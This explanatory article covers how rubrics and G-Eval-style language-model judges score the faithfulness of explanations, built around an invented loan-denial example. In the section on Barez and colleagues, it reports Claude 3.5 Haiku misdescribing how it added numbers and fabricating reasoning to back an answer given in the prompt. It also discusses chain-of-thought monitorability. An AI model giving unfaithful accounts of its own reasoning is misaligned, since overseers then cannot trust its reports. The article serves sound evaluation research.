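# Scoring the faithfulness of explanations with rubrics and G-Eval-style language-model judges

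## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, and what a judge can see

A language-model judge is a language model that scores a text using written criteria and a scale that the user supplies, sometimes with a few lines of reasoning. Researchers use these judges to grade summaries, translations, chatbot replies and the explanations AI systems give for their own outputs, and faithfulness is one of the qualities they ask the judges to grade. A common way to grade it comes from *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), where a model turns a criterion into a list of evaluation steps and then fills in a form with a score.

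People could judge faithfulness instead, but the main argument against using them is cost. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, call human evaluation the gold standard but find it expensive, slow and prone to vary between raters. *Metric Match* (2026) gives a figure of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist's labels. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing, but they count the words a text shares with a reference answer, which someone has to write first, and Liu and colleagues note that they correlate poorly with human ratings. Malin and colleagues found that language-model judges commonly correlate best with human judgments. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing people with these judges where the stakes are low and the quality being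 judged is well defined, but keeps experts as the standard for matters such as safety and mental health.

"Faithfulness" has two meanings in this literature, and what a judge can see is very different for each.

### Faithful to a document, or faithful to a model

In work on summaries, a text is faithful if a given document supports everything it says. This is called faithfulness to the source, or factual consistency. Liu and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful summary. The news article reports that Paul Merson restarted a row with the footballer Andros Townsend after Townsend came on with seven minutes left in a match, but the summary says that Merson came on. Anyone with both texts can find the mistake, and in principle a judge can too.

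Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on this kind of faithfulness. They compared its scores with human ratings of whether news summaries agreed with their articles, whether dialogue replies were based on the supplied facts, and other qualities such as fluency. They did not test whether G-Eval could detect if an explanation matched the workings of the model behind it.

"Explanation faithfulness" usually means faithfulness to the model, which is how accurately an explanation reports what actually produced the output of the model being explained (the explained model). A standard reference is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece that separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Either can occur without the other. They give the example of a text generator that learns to write explanations from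 examples of explanations. Its output will tend to convince people, but nothing in the training ties it to the decision being explained. They worry that if a court relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes the reasons given for it, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input where it departs from the model. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and which inputs. A rubric with a five-point scale can record degrees of faithfulness, but having such a scale doesn't establish that the scores measure faithfulness. How to measure it is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws the same distinction and points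 out that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

### Five sentences about a loan

An invented case helps to keep these ideas apart. A bank's model denies a loan, and the applicant receives this explanation:

1. The application was denied.
2. Income was too low.
3. The credit history was short.
4. The postcode played no part.
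5. Standard steps were followed.

The bank's engineers then rerun the model on the same application, changing only the postcode. The model approves the loan, so the postcode did play a part and the sentence about it is false. Raising only the income also reverses the decision, as does lengthening only the credit history, which supports the sentences about those two factors. The engineers can't test the sentence about standard steps because it contains no specific step or prediction. The opening sentence only repeats the decision.

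In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) check claims against the explained model and mark each one corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. Under these labels, the income and credit-history sentences are corroborated, the postcode sentence is refuted and the standard-steps sentence is inconclusive.

A judge checking faithfulness to the source, here the application form, can confirm that the income is low and the history short. The form contains a postcode but no record of what the model did with it, so comparing the explanation with the form can't expose the false sentence. The explanation also sounds plausible, because it offers two ordinary reasons and rules out one that the applicant might have suspected. Kim and colleagues measured how much sounding right can differ from being right. They used explanations that a plain language model wrote about game-playing AI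 policies. A G-Eval-style judge gave these explanations an average fluency score of 0.99 out of 1, but when an evaluator model used them to predict what the policy would do next, only 14% of its predictions came true.

An explanation's faithfulness is also separate from whether the model's answer is correct. Denying the loan may have been the right decision because the applicant would have defaulted, however the model reached it. For *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled the faithfulness of reasoning traces, the chains of thought that a model writes before its answer, from four models. They labelled 185 of the 790 traces that ended in a correct answer as unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 that ended in a wrong answer as faithful. Unfaithful traces were more common among those with wrong answers (52%) than among those with correct ones (23%), but a judge that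 judged faithfulness by whether the answer was correct would have mislabelled 374 of the 1,183 traces, nearly a third.

The literature disagrees about whether leaving something out makes an explanation unfaithful. Suppose the bank deletes the postcode sentence. The engineers can't refute anything that remains, but the explanation now omits something that decided the case. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) would call it incomplete, but not unfaithful for that reason alone, since a short explanation in words cannot list every influence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, are stricter. They require an explanation to report all the causally important computations, though not every internal one. They also require that the stated steps matter to the conclusion and that the conclusion depend on them. The shortened explanation fails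 by their standard. Whoever writes a rubric has to choose between these standards, because a judge given the word "faithful" and no further instruction could reasonably apply either.

### Two banks, one explanation

The main theoretical objection to scoring faithfulness to the model from text alone needs only one more bank.

Bank A's model weighs income and credit history and ignores the postcode. Bank B's model is the one above. The same person applies to both banks, both models deny the loan, and both banks send the same five-sentence explanation. The sentence "The postcode played no part" is true at Bank A and false at Bank B. The judge receives the application, the decision and the explanation, which are identical for the two banks.

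The judge's score is a function *J*(*x*, *y*, *e*) of the input *x*, the output *y* and the explanation *e*. All three are the same for both banks, so the score is the same too, or is drawn from the same distribution if the judge samples its scores at random. But faithfulness also depends on the model being explained, which *J* never receives. If the judge must call the postcode sentence true or false and gives the same answer for both banks, it will be right about one and wrong about the other. A larger judge or a better rubric won't help, because the missing fact is not in the prompt.

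*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a parallel result for detectors that can do more than read. Its theorem covers any detector whose score depends only on how the explained model responds to a fixed set of interventions, such as edits to the input. If one mechanism uses the stated reasoning and another does not, but both respond identically to every intervention in the set, the detector must give them the same score. This is close to a tautology, because the score is a function of those responses, but it shows that a new kind of observation would help. Changing the postcode is enough to distinguish the two banks, because Bank A still denies the loan while Bank B approves it. A judge that only reads cannot make this or any other intervention.

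Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests that edit inputs and compare outputs measure a model's self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but does not establish it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applies the point to reasoning traces. A trace may contain everything needed to reach the answer without the model having relied on it, and finding out whether the model relied on it requires altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

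Jacovi and Goldberg list, among the assumptions that evaluators tend to make without stating them, the idea that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two banks are possible even under this assumption, because their models make the same prediction on this application but different predictions on others. The assumption doesn't help the judge, which sees only this application.

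Barez and colleagues describe a real example. Researchers traced the internal features that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, used to add 36 and 59. Some did ordinary addition, while others worked like a lookup table for "something near 36" plus "something near 60". When the model explained its method, it described the schoolbook procedure of adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup. The same explanation would be accurate for a program that did carry. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites another finding, that the same model fabricated a chain of reasoning to support an answer already in the prompt. The fabrication was visible in the attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced which, but not in the text.

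### Why a text-only score can still be worth something

Many unfaithful explanations have flaws that a judge can see. Shen and colleagues base their benchmark on the premise that unfaithfulness "often leaves observable traces", and the most common sign their annotators recorded was a skipped step. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the right value, 13, a few lines later and reaches the correct perimeter. A reader can see without access to the model that the written steps did not produce the answer. If the bank's explanation had described the income as too low "for an area like yours", it would have contradicted its own sentence about the postcode, and a careful judge could have caught it.

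How much a judge can detect this way depends on the kind of failure. In the scheme of Barez and colleagues, silent corrections like the one in the triangle example are visible in the text. If a hint in the prompt steered the answer and the trace rationalises it, a tester has to vary the prompt to find out. Shortcuts like the one in the addition example can leave the text coherent and be detectable only inside the model. A contradiction in the text is therefore solid evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that it is faithful.

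At best, a text-only score is an estimate based on similar cases. Suppose one in five bank models whose explanations include the postcode sentence actually uses the postcode. A well-calibrated judge should then give the sentence a one-in-five chance of being false for both Bank A and Bank B. A regulator could use that estimate as evidence when deciding which banks to inspect first, but it doesn't prove whether either bank's model uses the postcode.

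Nobody knows how often unfaithful traces show visible signs of being unfaithful. Like a judge, the annotators who produced Shen and colleagues' labels could not observe the reasoning inside the models, so they relied on visible signs. They would have labeled an unfaithful trace without such signs as faithful, and we can't tell from the data how many of those there were.

Another argument for trusting reasoning traces is that a model may need its written steps to solve hard problems, which would make the text part of the computation as well as a report on it. Barez and colleagues give this argument some weight, but caution that a model might use its trace to reach the answer to one question and then write a trace that has no effect on its answer to the next. The argument doesn't apply to explanations written after the decision, such as the bank's letter.

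### Human raters read the same page

Human judges have the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should have no role in evaluating faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation, and they end up judging plausibility instead. Evidence that an explanation helps its users does not show that it is faithful either. They describe a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected what the model had relied on.

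In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace affects a later one. They took traces on simple arithmetic problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence to see whether its meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees then read the original traces and picked, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the majority choice was right only about 40% of the time.

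In the sample question, the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and the sentence that stated the problem's figures was a wrong one. Readers do misjudge what influences the text, but a filler phrase can influence the next sentence without affecting the final answer, so the result probably overstates how badly people would do at identifying what determined the answer.

If human raters had only the text, a judge's high agreement with them shows just that the judge reads the way people do. Agreement between judges shows even less. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human-rights cases, three language-model judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness far better than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average,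 at 0.16 to 0.33. Some of that weakness must come from the humans, because the average score of people who barely agree is a noisy measure.

Plausible explanations can also sway judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges a picture, a question and a candidate answer, and varied only the explanation. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers with no explanation and 29.7% with an ordinary plausible one. They also accepted more of the right answers, so on average the explanations made judges more willing to accept any answer without clearly changing how well they told right from wrong. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation. In this task, the judges could see the evidence that an answer was wrong, because it was in the picture. The page contains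 no such evidence about the postcode sentence. A judge with the engineers' test result in its prompt, or a human rater with it in their folder, could mark the sentence false at once.

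## How criteria and scoring standards are written for a judge

A test result in the prompt helps only if the judge has instructions for using it. A rubric provides them through an explicit set of criteria, a scale, and a description of what earns each score. It should specify whether a test result outweighs a reasonable-sounding sentence, how to treat a sentence the engineers never tested, and how much one false sentence should lower the score.

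Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey how people write rubrics for language models. They expect criteria to be plainly worded, organised, divided into independent parts, and checkable, so that two evaluators working separately should reach the same result. Of these requirements, checkability is the difficult one to meet when scoring faithfulness to the model with a judge that has only the text.

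### The parts of a rubric

A rubric has to define its criterion, since "faithful" has more than one meaning. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) clearly define it as faithfulness to the source. They collected answers from nine models to 596 questions and summarisation tasks, then gave people and language-model judges the same rubric for scoring them. Its faithfulness question was how much of the information in the output appears in the input or retrieved passages, or follows from them by common sense.

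The unit is whatever receives a score, such as a whole explanation, a sentence or a single claim. Smaller units make faults easier to locate, but someone has to split the text into them. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a model to detect claims that a document doesn't support, and they also tried splitting each claim into separate facts with a prompt taken from earlier work. One example in that prompt splits a sentence about a parkway that opened after "almost two decades" of community requests. The split version drops the word "almost", so a judge would be checking something the writer never claimed.

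Anchors describe what each point on the scale means. Spiliopoulou and colleagues base theirs on how much of the information is supported: none, some, about half, most or all. They also give an example of an output that should score low, a one-sentence summary that puts a meeting on January 3 when the right date is January 2. The summary gets the weekday and time right, so most of its information is supported, and under the anchors it should get the second-highest score. An evaluator who follows the example will therefore score a mostly correct summary with one serious mistake lower than an evaluator who follows the anchors.

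Some rubrics also require the judge to point to evidence. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare Euclid's proofs with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Before giving any scores, the judge must write two to four sentences on each criterion, citing particular parts of both proofs. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) scored explanations of language models' answers, listing the score before a short justification. A language model writes its output in order, so a justification written after the score can't have influenced that score unless the judge also reasons before answering.

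A rubric needs a rule for claims the judge can't check. Si and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if it contradicts the document or can't be verified from it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues let evaluators answer "not applicable" when the task doesn't require sticking to a text. Kim and colleagues use the label "inconclusive".

The strict rule makes sense for faithfulness to the source, where any claim missing from the document is an error, but less so for faithfulness to the model, where an untested claim may well be true.

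### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Chen and colleagues classify rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric produces one overall score. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and Chen and colleagues put G-Eval in this group. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. For the bank's letter, a judge using a holistic rubric might rate the explanation's faithfulness from 1 to 5. With an analytic rubric, the judge might give separate marks for the accuracy of the stated reasons and for completeness. With an atomic rubric, it might answer the question "Did the decision stay the same when only the postcode changed?"

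Some rubrics score a final output, and others score the steps leading to it. Scoring the steps can reveal when a model reached a right answer through bad reasoning.

A holistic score is quick to produce and lets the evaluator weigh faults against one another. But two evaluators can both give a 3 for opposite reasons, and readers can't tell that from the number. Analytic scores show where the fault lies, but they require deciding how much each dimension counts. Dimensions can also overlap. A missing step in one of Mao and colleagues' formal proofs could lose marks for both step coverage and proof structure.

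Atomic questions are the easiest to answer consistently, and some don't need a judge. Mao and colleagues use a script, which gives the same answer every time, to check that a formal proof keeps Euclid's steps in order and proves each proposition he cites before the step that relies on it. Human experts decide whether each formal statement means the same as Euclid's sentence.

The main drawbacks of atomic rubrics are longer computing time and lost nuance. Si and colleagues found that splitting claims improved detection somewhat but took two to four times as long, and they advise against it unless the gain in accuracy is significant. Under their rule, a claim also counts as unsupported if any fact in it is unsupported, however minor.

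Worked examples seem to help judges, at least when they score faithfulness to a source. Si and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on twelve sets of labelled claims, with and without examples in the prompt. Examples raised GPT-4o's average score from 76.1 to 82.5 and o1's from 76.8 to 85.1, although GPT-4o did slightly worse on one set and o1 on two. Rubrics can help human raters too. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Shi and colleagues in which raters agreed with one another significantly more when they shared a rubric.

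The effect of complexity is less clear. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study, raters had a detailed description for each of the five faithfulness scores, but only short labels such as "somewhat helpful" for the seven-point helpfulness scale. All three raters agreed more often on faithfulness (83% of the time, against 68% for helpfulness), but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was lower for faithfulness (0.15) than for helpfulness (0.47).

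The two measures diverge because the ratings were heavily skewed. If three raters each independently gave the top mark to a random 95% of items, all three would agree on about 86% of them. So the low alpha may reflect a shortage of unfaithful answers more than a bad rubric. The judges also tracked human scores best on helpfulness and completeness, the dimensions where people agreed most with one another. These results don't isolate the effect of complexity, because the qualities being judged differed along with the wording.

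Mao and colleagues' results have a similar problem, because their human reviewers and their judge used different rubrics. The reviewers gave each formal proof one score from 0 to 5 for how well it preserved Euclid's route, then said which of two versions they preferred. The judge scored five dimensions. People favoured the new proofs 2.89 times as often as an older set, and the judge favoured them 5.2 times as often. We can't tell how much of that gap comes from the rubric and how much from the judge.

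### What the wording of real rubrics captures

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for rubrics that measure quite different things. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) contains a prompt for scoring whether a person could follow a model's reasoning trace (legibility) and whether the trace is complete (coverage), with coverage scored from 0 to 4. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) label how well a trace supports its own answer as 0, ½ or 1.

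| Rubric | What the judge compares | What earns full marks | What the wording captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues, 0–10 | Prompt, answer and explanation | The right evidence, a plausible mechanism, and nothing generic or contradictory | Faithfulness to the model in the definition, but partly plausibility in the points |
| *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, coverage 0–4 | Trace and final output | All the reasoning the model needed | Completeness, which is one part of faithfulness to the model |
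| Rahman and colleagues, 0, ½ or 1 | Problem, reasoning and answer | Reasoning that would lead to the stated answer | Agreement within the text |
| Mao and colleagues, five scores of 0–5 | Textbook proof and formal proof | The same objects, steps, structure, citations and assumptions | Faithfulness to the source |
| Si and colleagues, three scores of 1–5 | Document, claim and explanation | Clear, useful and detailed writing | Plausibility |

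Bhatia and colleagues come closest to defining faithfulness to the model. They tell the judge to assess whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour and not to reward a persuasive story. But the judge sees no record of what happened inside the model, so the definition has to rely on evidence the model "likely used" and a mechanism that "plausibly accounts" for the answer. Four of the ten points are for identifying the parts of the prompt that probably drove the answer, four are for "mechanistic plausibility", and two are for being specific and free of contradictions. The plausibility points require a coherent causal story connecting the evidence to the answer.

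Giving four of the ten points for mechanism could skew comparisons between methods. Bhatia and colleagues turned the output of several interpretability methods into short explanations and had the judge score them. Their own method, which traces how concepts gain influence through a model's layers, averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attention, which only picks out influential words, averaged 0.23. Some of this gap may come from the rubric, because a list of influential words contains no mechanism and is unlikely to earn those four points even when every word on it is right.

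They also describe the rubric as checking for the cue that *should* control the model's interpretation, but a different cue may have actually controlled it. In one example, the prompt states that Chad's capital has just been renamed Canberra, then asks whether the capital is named Canberra. The model answers "No". An explanation that appealed to real-world geography scored 2.15 out of 10 from the judge and 3.30 from people. But a model that ignored the renaming and relied on real-world geography would also have answered "No", so the explanation may well have accurately described how the model reached its answer, despite its low scores.

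Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed. According to the prompt, a trace in the wrong language can score 0 for legibility and still get full marks for coverage, and neither score measures whether the trace is consistent with the final answer. A judge can work out what someone would need to solve the problem, but not what this model used. The bank's letter could get full marks for coverage at both banks, since a low income and a short credit history are enough to justify a denial. The false sentence about the postcode would not lower the score, because coverage concerns missing reasoning.

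Rahman and colleagues give the judge a narrower task, which is to assess "alignment, not correctness", so sound reasoning towards a wrong answer can score 1. This can catch real failures, such as one they describe in a model trained to give whichever answer most of its attempts agreed on. The model calculated a mass of 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. By the rubric's wording, that response would score 0.

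The scoring standards also allow minor algebra slips if the derivation still clearly leads to the answer. This is fair to a model that makes a small mistake, but it could also excuse the silent correction in Barez and colleagues' triangle example, which showed that the trace was unfaithful. The bank's letter would probably score a 1, since its stated reasons support a denial.

The Euclid rubric can be much more exact because the judge has both proofs in full. Euclid shows by contradiction that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. One valid Lean proof reaches the same conclusion by laying the triangle over its own mirror image and uses none of Euclid's steps. Under the anchors for step coverage, a proof without the textbook's essential strategy gets 0, even if it proves a related result. Mao and colleagues also tell the judge not to deduct marks for details that Lean requires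 but Euclid didn't need to write. A bank could use a similar rubric if its model came with a written account of every step, but neural networks don't.

Si and colleagues use their three scales to score their detector's explanations, and don't claim that the scales measure faithfulness to the detector. Readability measures how clear and logical the writing is. Helpfulness measures whether the user understands why the model reached its conclusion, which assumes that the explanation gives the real reason. Explanations score higher on informativeness when they include specific details, so the bank could raise its score by adding that the applicant's income was $1,800 below the required level, even if its model has no required level.

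An explanation can get full marks on all three of these scales and still be unfaithful. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the detector's explanations averaged 90.4 out of 100, while the reasoning traces it wrote before them averaged 74.0. The traces are less polished, but they may be closer to what produced the verdicts.

### A rubric for the loan letter

Suppose the bank starts with this rubric:

> Rate the faithfulness of the explanation from 1 (not faithful) to 5 (very faithful). A faithful explanation gives an accurate and convincing account of the decision.

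The judge receives the application, the decision and the letter. It could reasonably give a 5, because two of the reasons match the form and nothing contradicts it, or a 3, because "Standard steps were followed" is empty. Either way, Bank A and Bank B get the same score. The word "convincing" makes this worse by adding marks for plausibility.

A repaired version gives the judge the engineers' results and explains how to use them:

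> Score the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reports what led this model to deny this application. Ignore style, length and whether the reasons are good ones. You have the application, the decision, the explanation and a log of reruns. In each rerun, the engineers changed one entry in the application and kept the others fixed. Use only the log to decide what the model relied on. Label each sentence of the explanation separately, skipping those that only repeat the decision. Label a claim *corroborated* if a rerun tests and supports it, *refuted* if a rerun tests and contradicts it, and *inconclusive* if no rerun tests it. Quote the log entry behind each corroborated or refuted label. Then list as omissions all application entries that reversed the decision when changed and that the explanation does not mention. Finally, give a score: 5 if at least one claim is corroborated,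 none is refuted or inconclusive, and there are no omissions; 4 if at least one is corroborated, none is refuted, at least one is inconclusive, and there are no omissions; 3 if at least one is corroborated, none is refuted, and there is at least one omission; 2 if at least one is corroborated and at least one is refuted; and 1 if at least one is refuted and none is corroborated. Give no score if no claim is corroborated or refuted.

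Bank B's letter has two corroborated sentences, one refuted and one inconclusive, so it gets a 2. If Bank A's engineers run the same tests and find that changing either income or credit history reverses the decision but changing the postcode doesn't, the same letter gets a 4.

The table shows how changing one rule affects these scores. The last column gives the scores for Bank B's letter without the postcode sentence. The scores follow from the rules, assuming the judge applies them correctly.

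| Rule | Bank A | Bank B | Bank B, postcode sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric as written | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| No rule about omissions | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Inconclusive claims count as refuted | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge ignores inconclusive claims | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Score depends on the share of claims corroborated | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| No log in the prompt | No score | No score | No score |

The omissions rule settles the previous section's dispute about incomplete explanations. It lowers Bank B's score from 4, the same as Bank A's, to 3 because Bank B's explanation leaves out the sentence about the postcode, which decided the case.

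Si and colleagues count inconclusive claims about documents as refuted. Doing the same here makes the two banks look alike again, because an empty sentence lowers Bank A's score as much as a false one lowers Bank B's. Ignoring inconclusive claims is too lenient, because a bank can then pad its letters with empty sentences without lowering its score.

If the judge scores by the share of claims that are faithful, with anchors like those of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Bank B gets a 3 because two of its four claims are faithful. The false denial about the postcode lowers the score no more than the remark about standard steps, though the denial matters far more to the applicant.

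Without the log, the repaired rubric gives no score, which I think is right for a judge that has no evidence about the model. But a bank can always avoid a low score by writing only "Standard steps were followed", so anyone using the rubric should report how many letters went unscored.

A log of three reruns, each changing one entry, can't show whether a fourth entry influenced the decision, so a score of 5 means only that the explanation passed the tests the engineers ran. Changing one entry at a time can also mislead the judge. If a low income and a short credit history were each enough for a denial, raising the income alone wouldn't change the decision, and the judge would mark a true sentence about income as refuted.

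### Drafting and revising rubrics

Experts can write the criteria, but it takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, about ten each.

Models can draft criteria with much less human effort. Some methods turn the task instructions into a checklist. Others compare good responses with bad ones to find what separates them, or collect past mistakes and write a criterion for each. A judge can also write new criteria for each item just before scoring it.

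Learning criteria from preferred responses is risky for faithfulness. If people chose the better explanation after reading only the text, the criteria a model derives from their choices will reflect what people find convincing. Working from known mistakes seems safer, provided someone established the mistakes by testing the explained model. The bank's engineers could supply a list of refuted sentences, and a model might detect that many of them deny a particular factor's influence.

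Many teams combine the two approaches. In Shi and colleagues' study, a model drafted the rubric, experts corrected it once, and judges then applied it at scale. This way, the experts spend their time on the definitions and anchors, where one mistake affects every score. A model could easily have drafted most of the loan rubric, but the bank would still have to decide whether omissions count.

Chen and colleagues also describe ways to improve a rubric after people have scored some of the same items:

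- Harada and colleagues repeatedly revised a rubric wherever the judge's scores differed from human ones. Even a minimal starting rubric ended up performing as well as one that people had written by hand.
- Chu and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors, such as a judge that often gives a 4 where people give a 2, and wrote a correction for each pattern.
- Yoshida and colleagues compared a judge's predictions with experts' comments to find criteria that the rubric lacked.

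Before changing a rubric's wording to resolve a disagreement over scores, someone should check what the human raters could see. For the loan letters, suppose the raters have the log, and half of them mark "Standard steps were followed" as refuted while the rest mark it as inconclusive. The rubric is unclear, and a sentence about untested claims would fix it. Now suppose the raters have only the letters and give Bank B's explanation a 5, while the judge, which has the log, gives it a 2. An automatic method would treat the gap as the judge's error and revise the rubric until the judge also gave a 5. The judge would then agree more with the raters but be worse at detecting the false sentence.

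## How G-Eval turns a criterion into a score

G-Eval starts from a criterion that a person has written and automates most of what follows.

### From the criterion to the form

Liu and colleagues print the full prompt they used to score the coherence of news summaries. They built it in this order:

1. The task introduction tells the judge that it will receive a summary of a news article and must rate it on one quality.
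2. The criterion gives the name of the quality, a scale from 1 to 5 and a definition.
3. Liu and colleagues added the line "Evaluation Steps:" and had a language model continue the text. It wrote three steps: find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.
4. They inserted the article and the summary below the steps.
5. The prompt ends with a form, marked "scores ONLY", in which the judge fills in a number next to the word "Coherence".
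6. A scoring function averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it.

Consistency is the closest to faithfulness of the qualities that Liu and colleagues scored with G-Eval. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reprints the consistency prompt they released. Its criterion is that a summary should contain only statements that the article entails. The generated steps are to identify the article's main facts, check the summary for claims the article doesn't support, and assign a score.

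These steps add little to the criterion, and Chiang and Lee observe that generated steps often only paraphrase it. The prompt also doesn't define the five scores, so the judge has no guidance on whether one serious error in an otherwise accurate summary deserves a 2 or a 4.

Much of the wording reads like instructions for human annotators, including a request to keep the document open while reviewing. Reusing such instructions helps avoid the problem in Mao and colleagues' comparison, where people and the judge used different rubrics. Chiang and Lee found the same problem in the released fluency prompt, which uses a scale of 1 to 3, although the human raters had used 1 to 5.

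### One list of steps for every item

Liu and colleagues call the evaluation steps a "chain of thought", which can be misleading because the term usually means the reasoning a model writes about a particular problem before answering it. In G-Eval, the model writes the steps before it has seen any summary, using only the task introduction and the criterion. The user then puts the same list, with steps such as "Read the news article carefully", in the prompt for every summary.

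The form has room only for a score, so the judge gives one without first writing out any reasoning about the summary. In the prompt for rating how engaging a dialogue reply is, one of the generated steps is to briefly explain the rating, but the form below is marked "scores ONLY", so the judge can't follow both instructions. The procedure doesn't check whether the judge carried out any of the steps.

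Liu and colleagues suggest the steps can also help explain the results. The steps can show how the judge was supposed to score summaries in general, but not why a particular summary got a 2.

Chiang and Lee tested the evaluation steps separately from the judge's reasoning. They kept the criterion fixed and compared four ways of asking for the score:

| Form | What the judge writes | Can written reasoning affect the score? |
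|---|---|---|
| Score only (G-Eval's form) | A number | No |
| Free text | Whatever it likes in reply to a question such as "How coherent is the summary?" | Only if it happens to reason first |
| Rate, then explain | A number, then reasons | No |
| Analyse, then rate | An analysis of the item, then a number | Yes |

With the free-text form, the judge still mostly wrote only a number. Chiang and Lee recommend asking for an explanation or analysis, which brought scores at least as close to human ratings as the score-only form did. They treat the evaluation steps as optional.

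The printed G-Eval prompt for detecting hallucinations departs from this pattern because it has no evaluation steps or numerical scale. It contains only a one-line definition of factual consistency, the article, the summary and the question "Does the summary contain factual inconsistency?" Liu and colleagues don't explain how they turned the answers into numbers to compare with human ratings. One natural way is to count "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0, which makes the weighted score the probability of "no". Because the printed prompt has no evaluation steps, G-Eval's hallucination results may not be evidence that such steps help.

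### Averaging over the possible scores

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. When the judge reaches the blank in the form, the tokens that matter are the possible scores. If these are *s*₁ to *sₙ*, and *p*(*sᵢ*) is the probability the judge gives to *sᵢ*, then

score = Σ *p*(*sᵢ*) × *sᵢ*

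The paper's own illustration applies this to the coherence of the summary that confused Paul Merson with Andros Townsend, and the result is 2.59.

Liu and colleagues had two reasons not to use the judge's written number as the score. On some tasks, the judge gives almost every item the same number, such as a 3 on a five-point scale, so its scores correlate weakly with human ratings. Judges also tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals, so many items tie although a reader could tell which is better. The weighted score can separate two items that would both have received a 3, because the judge may have assigned a higher probability to a 4 for one of them. In the paper's tests, the weighting raised one measure of agreement with people and lowered another.

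Liu and colleagues could read the probability of each score directly for GPT-3.5. OpenAI didn't provide these probabilities for GPT-4, so the researchers had the model score each item 20 times and estimated each score's probability from the share of runs that gave it. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 1 because the model then draws tokens in proportion to its own probabilities. A lower temperature would make the most likely score appear too often, and at 0 all 20 runs would normally give the same score.

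Suppose a judge scores two letters that explain loan decisions, with these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter X | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.30 |
| Letter Y | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.23 |

For Letter X, the calculation is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.30. The most likely score for both letters is 3, so they would tie if the judge gave only that score. Weighting the scores by probability puts Letter X ahead by 0.07.

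Twenty samples of each letter are too few to reliably detect a gap this small. The variance of a single sampled score is 0.91 for Letter X and 0.56 for Letter Y. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is therefore √((0.91 + 0.56) / 20), or about 0.27, nearly four times the gap. Letter Y would come out ahead more than a third of the time. Making the gap twice its standard error would take about 1,200 samples of each letter.

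The noise matters less for averages over many letters. If two banks each send 100 letters as variable as these, sampling adds an error of only about 0.03 to the difference between their averages. So 20 samples may be enough to compare banks but not to rank two similar letters.

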